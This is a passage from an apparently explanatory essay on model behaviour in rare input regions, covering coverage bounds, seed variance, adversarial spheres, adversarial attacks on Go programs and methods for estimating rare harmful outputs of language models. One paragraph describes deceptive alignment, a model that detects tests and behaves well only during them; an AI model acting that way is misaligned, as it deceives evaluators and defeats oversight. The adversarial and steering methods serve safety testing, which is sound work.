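This divergence is for whole responses, so it grows with their length. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the divergences of the individual tokens also add up. If each token contributes 0.16 nats, the earlier estimate for Chinchilla, a response of a thousand tokens has a divergence of 160 nats. The bound then guarantees only that at most 10% of responses are too unlikely by a factor of about 10⁶⁹⁵ or more. Chen and colleagues show that the growth with length can be unavoidable. They study a simple family of sequence models with a single parameter. For any method that picks a model from this family, there is a data distribution for which the divergence is at least H/(4n) at least a quarter of the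 time, where H is the length and n the number of examples.

### Why coverage can be good when the loss is not

Chen and colleagues begin with a single event of probability p. The model that best fits n examples gives the event its observed frequency. If n is much smaller than 1/p, the event is probably missing from the sample, so the model gives it zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite. But the event contributes at most p to the coverage profile, and p is small compared with 1/n. If n is much larger than 1/p, the observed frequency is very likely more than half the event's true probability, so the profile is zero at N = 2. For any n, the profile is with high probability at most a small multiple of 1/n.

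Their main theorem extends this to general families of models that contain the true distribution. It concerns the *maximum-likelihood* model, which has the lowest training log loss in its family. With high probability and for N of at least 8, its coverage profile is at most a constant times

(1 / ln N) × F + G.

F measures how many clearly different models the family contains at a fine resolution, relative to the number of examples. G measures the same at a very coarse resolution, where two models count as different only if they disagree about some response by a factor of roughly a power of N. G also includes a term of order 1/n to allow for an unrepresentative sample. Neither F nor G depends explicitly on the length of the responses. For a linear sequence model with d parameters, the limit is about d/n times some logarithms, and the length appears only inside a logarithm. This is what Chen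 and colleagues mean by saying that coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy (the average log loss).

The proof resembles the commenter's original argument. Suppose a model makes 1% of true responses at least a thousand times too unlikely. A sample of a million will contain about 10,000 such responses, and each raises the model's loss by at least 6.9 nats compared with the true distribution, for a total of about 69,000 nats. The model can offset this only by giving the other examples higher probabilities than the true distribution does, and F measures the most any model can gain this way by chance. If that limit is below 69,000 nats, the model can't have the lowest training loss, because the true distribution has a lower one. The guarantee holds however badly the model does on the responses it misses, because the argument uses only the minimum of 6.9 nats for each.

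Training may not reach the maximum-likelihood model. For linear sequence models trained in a single pass, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can have a coverage profile that grows in proportion to response length. Some prompts produce gradients that also grow with length, which forces a small step size and slows learning on other prompts. Dividing each gradient by its size removes the dependence on length. They suspect that Adam has a similar advantage but have not proved it.

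### Experiments on graphs

Nobody can compute KL divergence or coverage for ordinary text, because both require the true probability of each response. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models on an artificial graph reasoning task, where they could measure both.

In one experiment, the KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The researchers measured the chance that at least one of N attempts was correct for each saved version of the model. KL divergence and coverage predicted this chance about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N. The version with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one for repeated attempts. A different selection rule picked better versions. It compares the versions and looks for responses that one of them makes far too unlikely.

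Another experiment used problems of different lengths, which the 2026 conference version of *The Coverage Principle* gives as 8, 16 and 24. After training, the KL divergence was roughly proportional to length, while the coverage profile at N = 16 did not depend on length. The bound only guarantees that the KL divergence is at least 1.8 times the profile at this N. The measured ratio was far larger, so the bound was very conservative here.

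These results show that a model can find correct answers even when its sequence-level loss is large. However, they come from one artificial task, and the theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution. Chen and colleagues prove weaker guarantees without that assumption.

### What coverage leaves open for a rare prompt

The coverage profile is an average over prompts and over the responses in the data, so, like the average loss, it can be small even when the model does badly on rare prompts. If a set of prompts has probability δ, the share of responses within that set whose probability the model badly underestimates can be as large as Cov_N / δ. With an overall profile of 1%, the model could badly underestimate the probability of every response to a set of prompts that makes up 1% of the distribution.

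In the two-context example, 90% of the answers in the rare context are "yes", but the model gives "yes" only a ninth of that probability. At N = 8, the profile within that context is therefore 90%, but this adds only 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall profile. The theorem's bound includes a term of order 1/n, so it can't rule out such an error until the sample is much larger than a million examples.

Rare responses to common prompts have just as little weight. Chen and colleagues assume that the data contain good responses with a reasonable probability, such as 10%, and ask whether the model preserves them. In the googol example, a model that assigns zero probability to every high-reward run adds only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to its coverage profile.

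Their analysis also assumes that prompts after training follow the same distribution as the training prompts. They note that a mismatch would add a factor to the guarantee. If a user sends only prompts from a region of probability δ, in the same relative proportions as in training, that factor is 1/δ.

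## What trained networks do in rare regions

The bound E/δ limits how wrong a model can be in a rare region, but a trained network may be far more accurate there than the bound guarantees. Researchers can check this by training several networks to the same loss and comparing their outputs on unusual inputs.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared trained models on image, text and medical data in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave differently on other inputs.

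If the data don't determine the right rule, copies of a network trained in the same way should fail differently from one another. A spurious correlation, such as the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds, should instead make every well-trained copy fail in the same way, because using it lowers the loss.

Early case counts, for example, can leave the later course of an epidemic undetermined. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.6 with D = 2 days and β = 0.15 with D = 20 days. But at the peak, about 1.5% of the population is infected in the first case and 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that when they fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial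 value of D.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pre-trained classifier. The table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy across copies, in per cent. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The corrupted pictures are ImageNet test pictures at the strongest level of corruption.

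| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. On average, two copies disagreed on the labels of 16% of ordinary test pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures.

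The copies differ less in average accuracy than in their individual answers. Pixelation lowered their accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, and changing the seed typically moved the result by only two or three points. Someone who had tested a few copies could predict fairly well how accurate the next one would be on pixelated pictures, but not which pictures it would get wrong.

The medical results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. For a skin-disease model, D'Amour and colleagues split the test set by skin type, and the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four types they analysed. That type made up a fifth of the test pictures, so it was not a rare region.

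They also fine-tuned 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between how strongly a version associated a profession with women and the actual share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The value of δ is unknown in all of these tests. For example, nobody counted how many heavily pixelated photographs ImageNet contains. The results therefore show that the loss leaves some behaviour undetermined, but not how this freedom grows as a region becomes rarer. They probably also understate the freedom, because changing the seed produces only a few of the models that would fit equally well.

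D'Amour and colleagues show theoretically that two models with the same average error can have different weak points. For minimum-norm models with random features, they could choose a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled one model's error and hardly affected another's.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the corresponding argument for language models. Two models can have zero or nearly zero KL divergence from each other and still behave very differently. Suppose every training text consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt that begins with b then has probability zero. One model might continue it so that the text has equal numbers of a's and b's, while another might write only b's, and no test on texts from the training distribution could distinguish them.

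### Language models with different seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine more training runs for each of five small Pythia language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five runs of each size to measure disagreement between runs, defined as the average KL divergence between two runs' next-token predictions. This would be zero if all the runs had learned the true distribution.

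The loss fell throughout training, but the copies did not steadily become more alike. They first became more similar as they learned how common each word is. Then, between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context, and their predictions moved apart. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

After training, the copies agreed closely on common tokens but disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training. The comparison with untrained models exaggerates the problem, because untrained models give all tokens nearly the same probability and so agree for a trivial reason. Still, the copies came to disagree more about rare tokens while approaching the true distribution on average.

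The test text had only 4,662 tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues also sorted predictions by the token that came next, which is a rough proxy for how rare the context was. Larger models agreed more, so the disagreement may be smaller in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. This is hard to check because few developers would train such a model five times.

### Errors that random sampling misses

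Different copies can fail on inputs common enough to test. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first published as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied errors too rare for any test set to contain. Each input was a point in 500-dimensional space, drawn uniformly from one of two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. The network had to identify which sphere the point came from.

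After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues then started from correctly classified points and moved along the same sphere in directions that increased the loss, and they found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they could find was on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

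These errors occur on inputs from the data distribution, so a population loss of zero would mean they have probability zero. The estimated loss on new data was below 10⁻⁹ nats. If that were the true population loss, at most about 1.4 in a billion inputs could be errors, because each error has a loss of at least 0.69 nats. But an estimate from a sample without errors leaves out their contribution to the population loss. Ten million samples without errors only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about three in ten million.

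A simpler network shows how this can happen. It rotates the input, squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a coefficient, and adds the results. If the sum is above 1, it classifies the input as being on the outer sphere. It classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. At a typical point on the inner sphere, the sum of the squared coordinates is split almost evenly between the two halves, so the weighted sum is about 0.8, well below 1. An error occurs only if the first half holds less than a sixth of the unweighted total, which has a probability below 10⁻³⁰. But an adversary can reach such an error by moving a typical point about 0.36 along the sphere, while two random points are usually about 1.41 apart.

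The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained resembled this example. After training on a million points, the simple network made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, although most of its coefficients were outside the allowed range. (The paper reports 325 of 500 coefficients outside the range and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in one place, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in another.) With 50 million points, the network reached a perfect solution.

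In another run, the network started from a perfect solution and was trained further. Its average loss on test data fell, but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps it was making errors again. Lowering the average loss can therefore worsen a network's performance in a rare region, even when it starts with the right answer there.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that most points on a high-dimensional sphere must be close to an error, whichever model makes the errors. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is usually within a few multiples of 1/√n of zero, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, wherever we place the poles. Errors are as far as possible from other points when they fill a cap around one pole, but even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. The approximation by Gilmer and colleagues gives the following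 limits for 500 dimensions.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | about 0.4 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10¹⁸ only makes the nearest error about four times as far away. So a region's probability measures how often random inputs fall in it, but not how hard it is to reach on purpose.

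The theorem does not show that errors are unavoidable. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that a person would not need a million points to notice that they all lie exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method built on distances between data points can classify the same spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of training data.

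Real pictures are also less evenly spread than points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of MNIST digits that was on average 6.59 away from other digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry did not force the errors to be that close. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain the altered pictures that fool real classifiers.

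### Superhuman Go programs

The same gap appears in KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than people. KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, so its training distribution was mostly positions that two copies of KataGo reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another network solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its suggested moves in any position, but it could not see the network's parameters.

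Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After they blocked this strategy, a second attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and each search step is called a *visit*. The second attacker won over 95% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting, and 72% against the original at ten million visits. Training this attacker took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

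The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering games into positions with rings of stones, which KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned to copy the method, and it also worked against other superhuman programs. Nobody measured how often such rings occur in KataGo's games against itself, but few normal games lead to them, so its average results did not reveal the weakness.

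KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-made ring positions, and later raised this share to a few tenths of a per cent. This stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against new attackers. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

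| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| More positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small interior | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 81% | 512 |
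| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

More search usually helped the defender. The elongated ring won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of the first attack in the table fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. The defences also meant that attacks took more compute to train. But none of them made KataGo safe from attack, and most of the successful attacks still used some kind of ring.

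The commenter's argument requires training points "similar to X", and these results show that similarity depends on the network. The rings differ in details that seem unimportant to a person, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them. After nine rounds, the defended network beat almost every ring it had trained against but still lost to a ring of a slightly different shape, so each kind of ring was in effect its own rare region.

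The developer had suggested that the convolutional network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a mixture of the two architectures, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

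### Regular behaviour far from the data

Some of a network's predictions in rare regions follow directly from its construction, so failures like these do not mean that its predictions there are random. Many networks consist of *ReLU units*, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit adds a bend to an otherwise straight function. A finite network has a finite number of bends, so if we move away from the data in any fixed direction, we eventually pass the last one. After that, the output changes at a constant rate. Keyulu Xu and colleagues studied this linear extrapolation in 2021.

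Suppose a ReLU network fits x²/4 almost perfectly between 0 and 2 and has no bends beyond 2. The curve has a slope of 1 at 2, so the network continues in a straight line with that slope. It predicts 3 at x = 4, where the true value is 4, and 9 at x = 10, where the true value is 25. We can predict these errors even though the loss doesn't constrain the network's outputs above 2. If the network does have bends beyond 2, its slope will change at each one, and the random seed may determine where they are.

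A classifier's log-odds usually follow the straight line, so its confidence approaches 100% far from the data unless the slope is zero. For example, Gilmer and colleagues found that in some directions their network confidently classified points with a radius above 2 as being on the inner sphere.

Kang and colleagues described a different default in 2023, in which predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This can happen if a strange input activates few of the network's learned features, so that the output depends mostly on the constant terms. If 30% of training pictures show cats and 70% show dogs, the best constant prediction under log loss is a 30% probability of "cat". A picture of static might get roughly that prediction because it looks like neither animal.

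The two defaults lead to opposite predictions about confidence. Which one applies depends on whether the unusual input makes the network's internal features larger or smaller. Multiplying every pixel by a hundred probably makes them larger, while blur may make them smaller. So we can sometimes predict behaviour in a rare region without data from it, but we need to know more than the region's probability and the model's loss.

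A predictable default can still be harmful. If a car's network always answers "no obstacle ahead" on unfamiliar inputs, it will be wrong when the car meets an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

### Rare tokens and improbable answers

Language models contain a simple example of parameters that the training loss never corrects. Developers may choose a model's vocabulary using different text from its training text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. Land and Bartolo studied such *under-trained tokens* in 2024.

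A model usually stores one list of numbers for reading each token. If a token never occurs in the training text, the model doesn't learn how to read it, and the token's list keeps its random starting values, apart from the effect of weight decay. The model does learn to almost never write the token, because it is never the right answer and each training step makes it slightly less likely. δ is zero for such a token, but a user may be able to produce it by typing a few characters.

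Improbable answers are a less extreme case. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues reported that language models are less accurate when the task or the correct answer is less probable, even on tasks with a fixed rule. One possible reason is that the model combines an uncertain solution to the task with patterns it has learned from what people usually write.

Suppose a model is decoding a secret message, and the evidence from the letters favours the right word over a similar one by 100 to 1. If the wrong word is a thousand times as common in text, the combined odds are 10 to 1 against the right word. Combining the odds this way gives the lowest average loss for a model that can't decode more reliably. A model at the exact optimum would be certain of the right word, because the code determines it.

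This suggests that newer models, which reason step by step before they answer, should depend less on how common the answer is. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the right word, and the reasoning produced evidence of a million to one for it, the odds would become 1,000 to 1 in its favour. But this assumes that the model carries out each step reliably, and a rare task may involve a rare step.

### Do the data determine what a network learns?

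The structure of the training data may determine what a network does in rare regions if the loss does not. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss, which shapes the course of training and thus the computations inside the network. Those computations determine how the network generalises. Two networks with the same training loss can give different answers elsewhere because they compute them differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that tests alone can't show that a widely used, general system is safe.

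Part of their argument comes from *singular learning theory*, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models such as neural networks. It assigns each solution a complexity λ, called the *local learning coefficient*. A lower λ means that more of the nearby parameter settings fit almost as well. For n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a simple solution U over a complex solution V is approximately

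n × (L_V − L_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) × ln n,

where L is each solution's loss. The first term favours the solution with the lower loss and grows in proportion to n. The second favours the simpler one but grows only with the logarithm of n.

In the two-context example, let U be a simple solution that makes the mistake in the rare context and V a more complex one that is right in both. U's loss is higher by 1.76 × 10⁻⁶ nats. If U's λ is lower by 10, the formula favours U until n reaches about 105 million, when the sample contains about 105 examples from the rare context. If U's λ is lower by 1,000, the switch comes at about 13 billion examples. The theory thus predicts that a Bayesian learner may treat a rare context like the common ones long after it has seen examples that contradict this.

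Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the theory mostly describes Bayesian inference, and that gradient descent does not necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours. To make a prediction from such a calculation, one would also have to measure the difference in λ for a real network.

Some evidence suggests that the training data strongly influences what networks do in rare regions. Adversarial pictures made to fool one classifier often fool others, which may even give them the same wrong label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a classifier only on altered pictures, such as pictures of birds that had been changed so that another network saw bicycles, and that were labelled "bicycle". The classifier did well on ordinary test pictures. The faint patterns in the altered pictures must therefore also occur in ordinary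 ones and help to predict their labels. The Go results fit this too, because programs from several developers shared a weakness that changing the architecture did not remove.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how four small language models, trained from different seeds, respond internally to text. Each point on a map represents one token in its context. The maps had very similar large-scale shapes, and all of them included a fin-shaped group of points related to spacing. As the fin developed during training, tokens broke away from the main body of the map in two of the models but not in the other two. The cause of this difference is unknown.

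The seed experiments rule out the strongest form of the claim, that the training data alone determine what a network does on rare inputs. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained on the same images, yet two copies typically gave different answers for half of the ObjectNet images. The data can at most narrow the possibilities, and which of the remaining ones a network learns depends on the seed. I think the claim is most plausible for behaviour that many copies share, such as the average drop in accuracy from pixelation, and least plausible for a single answer to a rare input.

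It is also uncertain whether researchers can measure the internal structure that matters. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models that had learned chess from sequences of moves against adversaries that chose moves to make the models fail. Some models had learned to predict the next recorded move, and others had learned a probability distribution over moves. The second kind was harder to attack, and its games against weaker adversaries lasted up to nearly three times as long. The researchers also used simple *probes* to read the position of the pieces from each model's internal activity. On five of the six training sets, the probes were less accurate for the models that were harder to attack. Using probe accuracy to predict which models would be harder to attack would therefore have given the wrong answer on those five sets, although a probe can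 miss information that a network stores in a complicated form.

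## Estimating and changing behaviour in rare regions

A model that fails once in a million uses will seem reliable to anyone who tries it a few hundred times, but in a billion uses it will fail about 1,000 times. At a million uses a day, the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%.

Inputs that are rare in training can also become common in deployment. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that the mix of inputs can change after training, and that people may search for inputs that cause failures, as the attackers of KataGo did. Suppose a region has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in training but contains 1% of one user's inputs. The mistake in the two-context example would add about 0.018 nats to the average loss on that user's inputs, ten thousand times as much as it adds in training.

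### What plain testing can rule out

The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to test the model on n random inputs. If the model fails with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. So if the model passes every test, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of inputs.

After a million tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which could still mean 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that a billion uses will produce at most one failure on average, we would need about three billion tests without a failure.

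This limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If no input is more than C times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most C times the rate in testing. For C = 1,000, a million tests without a failure limit the rate in use only to 0.3%. An attacker who sends the same strange input every time can make C enormous.

Wu and Hilton also consider *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only during tests. They suggest a test distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small. A failure could then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ under the test distribution and still matter in deployment, so testers would need to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

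### Estimating the probability of a rare input

Wu and Hilton call this problem *low-probability estimation*. Given a precisely defined input distribution, a deterministic model and a yes-or-no property of outputs, the task is to estimate how often a random input leads to an output with that property. Because the model is deterministic, such outputs are rare only when the inputs that produce them are rare.

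One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and weights each failure to correct for the change. If an input has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, a failure on it counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. In the two-context example, suppose a model fails on 80% of questions in the rare context and on none elsewhere, so its true failure rate is 8 × 10⁻⁷. A thousand random questions would almost certainly include none from the rare context. A tester could instead draw 500 of the thousand from the rare context, giving each a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The model would fail on about 400 of these, so the estimated failure rate would be 400 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, which is 8 × 10⁻⁷.

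The tester in this example already knows where the failures are, whereas Wu and Hilton's methods have to search for them. One method raises the probability of tokens that tend to favour the target output. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that spends more time on promising inputs.

Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target output, without needing to find a failure. The main version splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input.

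For example, suppose the target output occurs only if both parts are unusually large, and each is that large on one input in a thousand. Among 10,000 inputs, each part is large on about ten, but both are probably large on none. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 have both parts large, so the estimate is one in a million. This is right if the parts are independent, but too low if they tend to be large together, which can happen even when they are uncorrelated.

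Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token first as the next token, using random strings from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion samples per distribution to find tokens that ranked first with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each method only 65,536 model runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method that recombines parts, and both beat plain sampling.

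Each method replaces the missing data with an assumption. Importance sampling assumes that the search finds the important kinds of failing input, while the recombination method assumes independence. Search is impractical in Wu and Hilton's example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, because nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a particular hash. Treating the hash as random still gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that hash.

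### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted multilevel splitting to the same problem. They measure how close the model is to producing the target by how far the target token's score is below the highest other score. Their method starts with random activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the current level of closeness. It then repeats this at a higher level until some activations produce the target.

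The estimate is the product of the fractions of activations that pass each level. If one activation in ten passes each of six levels, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 activations per level, about 100 pass each level, so each fraction has a relative error of about 10%. If these errors are independent, the relative error of the product is roughly 23%. A plain sample of the same total size, 6,000 activations, would probably contain no successes.

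This method also deals with rare inputs, but it samples activations instead of searching for inputs. It draws them from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to ordinary activations and assumes that this distribution is also accurate far from the data. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to errors in the fitted tail. They also note that an activation sampled this way may not correspond to any possible text.

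Wu and Hilton found that the ranking of methods depends on how one scores the estimates. Their loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.70, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Importance sampling often returned zero because its search found nothing. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but this required the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

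Parulekar and Liu propose a family of proper losses that stay finite when the estimate is zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates of the same factor roughly equally, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, recombination did better than multilevel splitting because most of recombination's errors were overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might prefer overestimates.

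The true probabilities were themselves uncertain. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimated probability has a relative error of about 48%. All of these results also come from very small models with independent input tokens and single-token outputs, whereas real prompts are not random strings and a harmful plan takes many tokens.

### Rare responses to a fixed question

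Language models usually choose each token at random, so a model can give thousands of safe answers to a question and then a rare harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each question, at least one response was harmful for 74% of the questions.

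Another language model judged which responses were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With this many responses, even a very accurate judge can exaggerate the problem. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of questions with only harmless responses would still have at least one flagged.

To reduce the number of samples needed, they used importance sampling with a deliberately less safe version of the model. They made this version by *activation steering*. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones, and added the difference to its activity as it wrote. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response with probability 10⁻⁴, and the steered model gives it with probability 0.2. Each occurrence then has a weight of 10⁻⁴ / 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁴. The response should appear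 about 100 times in 500 samples from the steered model, for an estimate of 10⁻⁴, while 500 samples from the original model would probably not include it.

On these questions and on tests for flattery and invented facts, the estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also give estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

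The method assumes that the steered model readily produces every important kind of harmful response that the original model can give. This is similar to requiring a good coverage profile. If half of the original model's harmful responses are in French but the steered model almost always writes English, 500 samples may include no French ones, and the estimate will be half the true probability. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the steered model's predictions with the original's and by switching back to the original partway through a response. The method also requires access to the model's parameters.

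An accurate estimate for one question may be a poor guide to a similar question. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 0.28. A safety assessment therefore has to cover rare questions as well as rare responses.

### Forecasting the worst question

In 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to forecast how risky the worst inputs in deployment will be. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes the method in detail. The method gives each evaluation question a continuous risk score, such as −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the model responds harmfully. These scores are informative even if no harmful response occurs during the evaluation.

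The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a score falls linearly as the score rises. It fits a line to the highest scores, often the top ten, and extends it. Suppose one question in ten scores above −4, one in a hundred above −3.5 and one in a thousand above −3. Each tenfold drop in the share raises the score by 0.5, so one question in a million should score above −1.5. A score of −3 means that a harmful response has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a score of −1.5 means that it has a probability of 1%. The method can therefore forecast a serious risk even when every question in the evaluation looked extremely safe.

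Here it is the inputs that are rare, and two assumptions replace the missing data. The first is that the line stays straight out to the scale of deployment. The second is that the evaluation includes the kinds of question that will turn out worst. The two-context example violates the second assumption if the evaluation contains only the common context, because a line fitted to scores from that context can't show what happens in the rare one.

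According to Schwarzer and Niekum, Jones and colleagues showed that such forecasts often work. But when Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The score was the probability that a response began with an offensive word.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast from their own estimates. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to evaluation and 70% to deployment, and estimates from the first group were good predictors of the worst cases in the second. This was a fairly easy test, since nearly all of the 309 original questions had rewordings in both groups. A forecast for new subjects could be much less accurate.

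### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecasts are accurate. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set. They use the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version without protection against this, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses the gradient from a risk score only when following it would lower that score.

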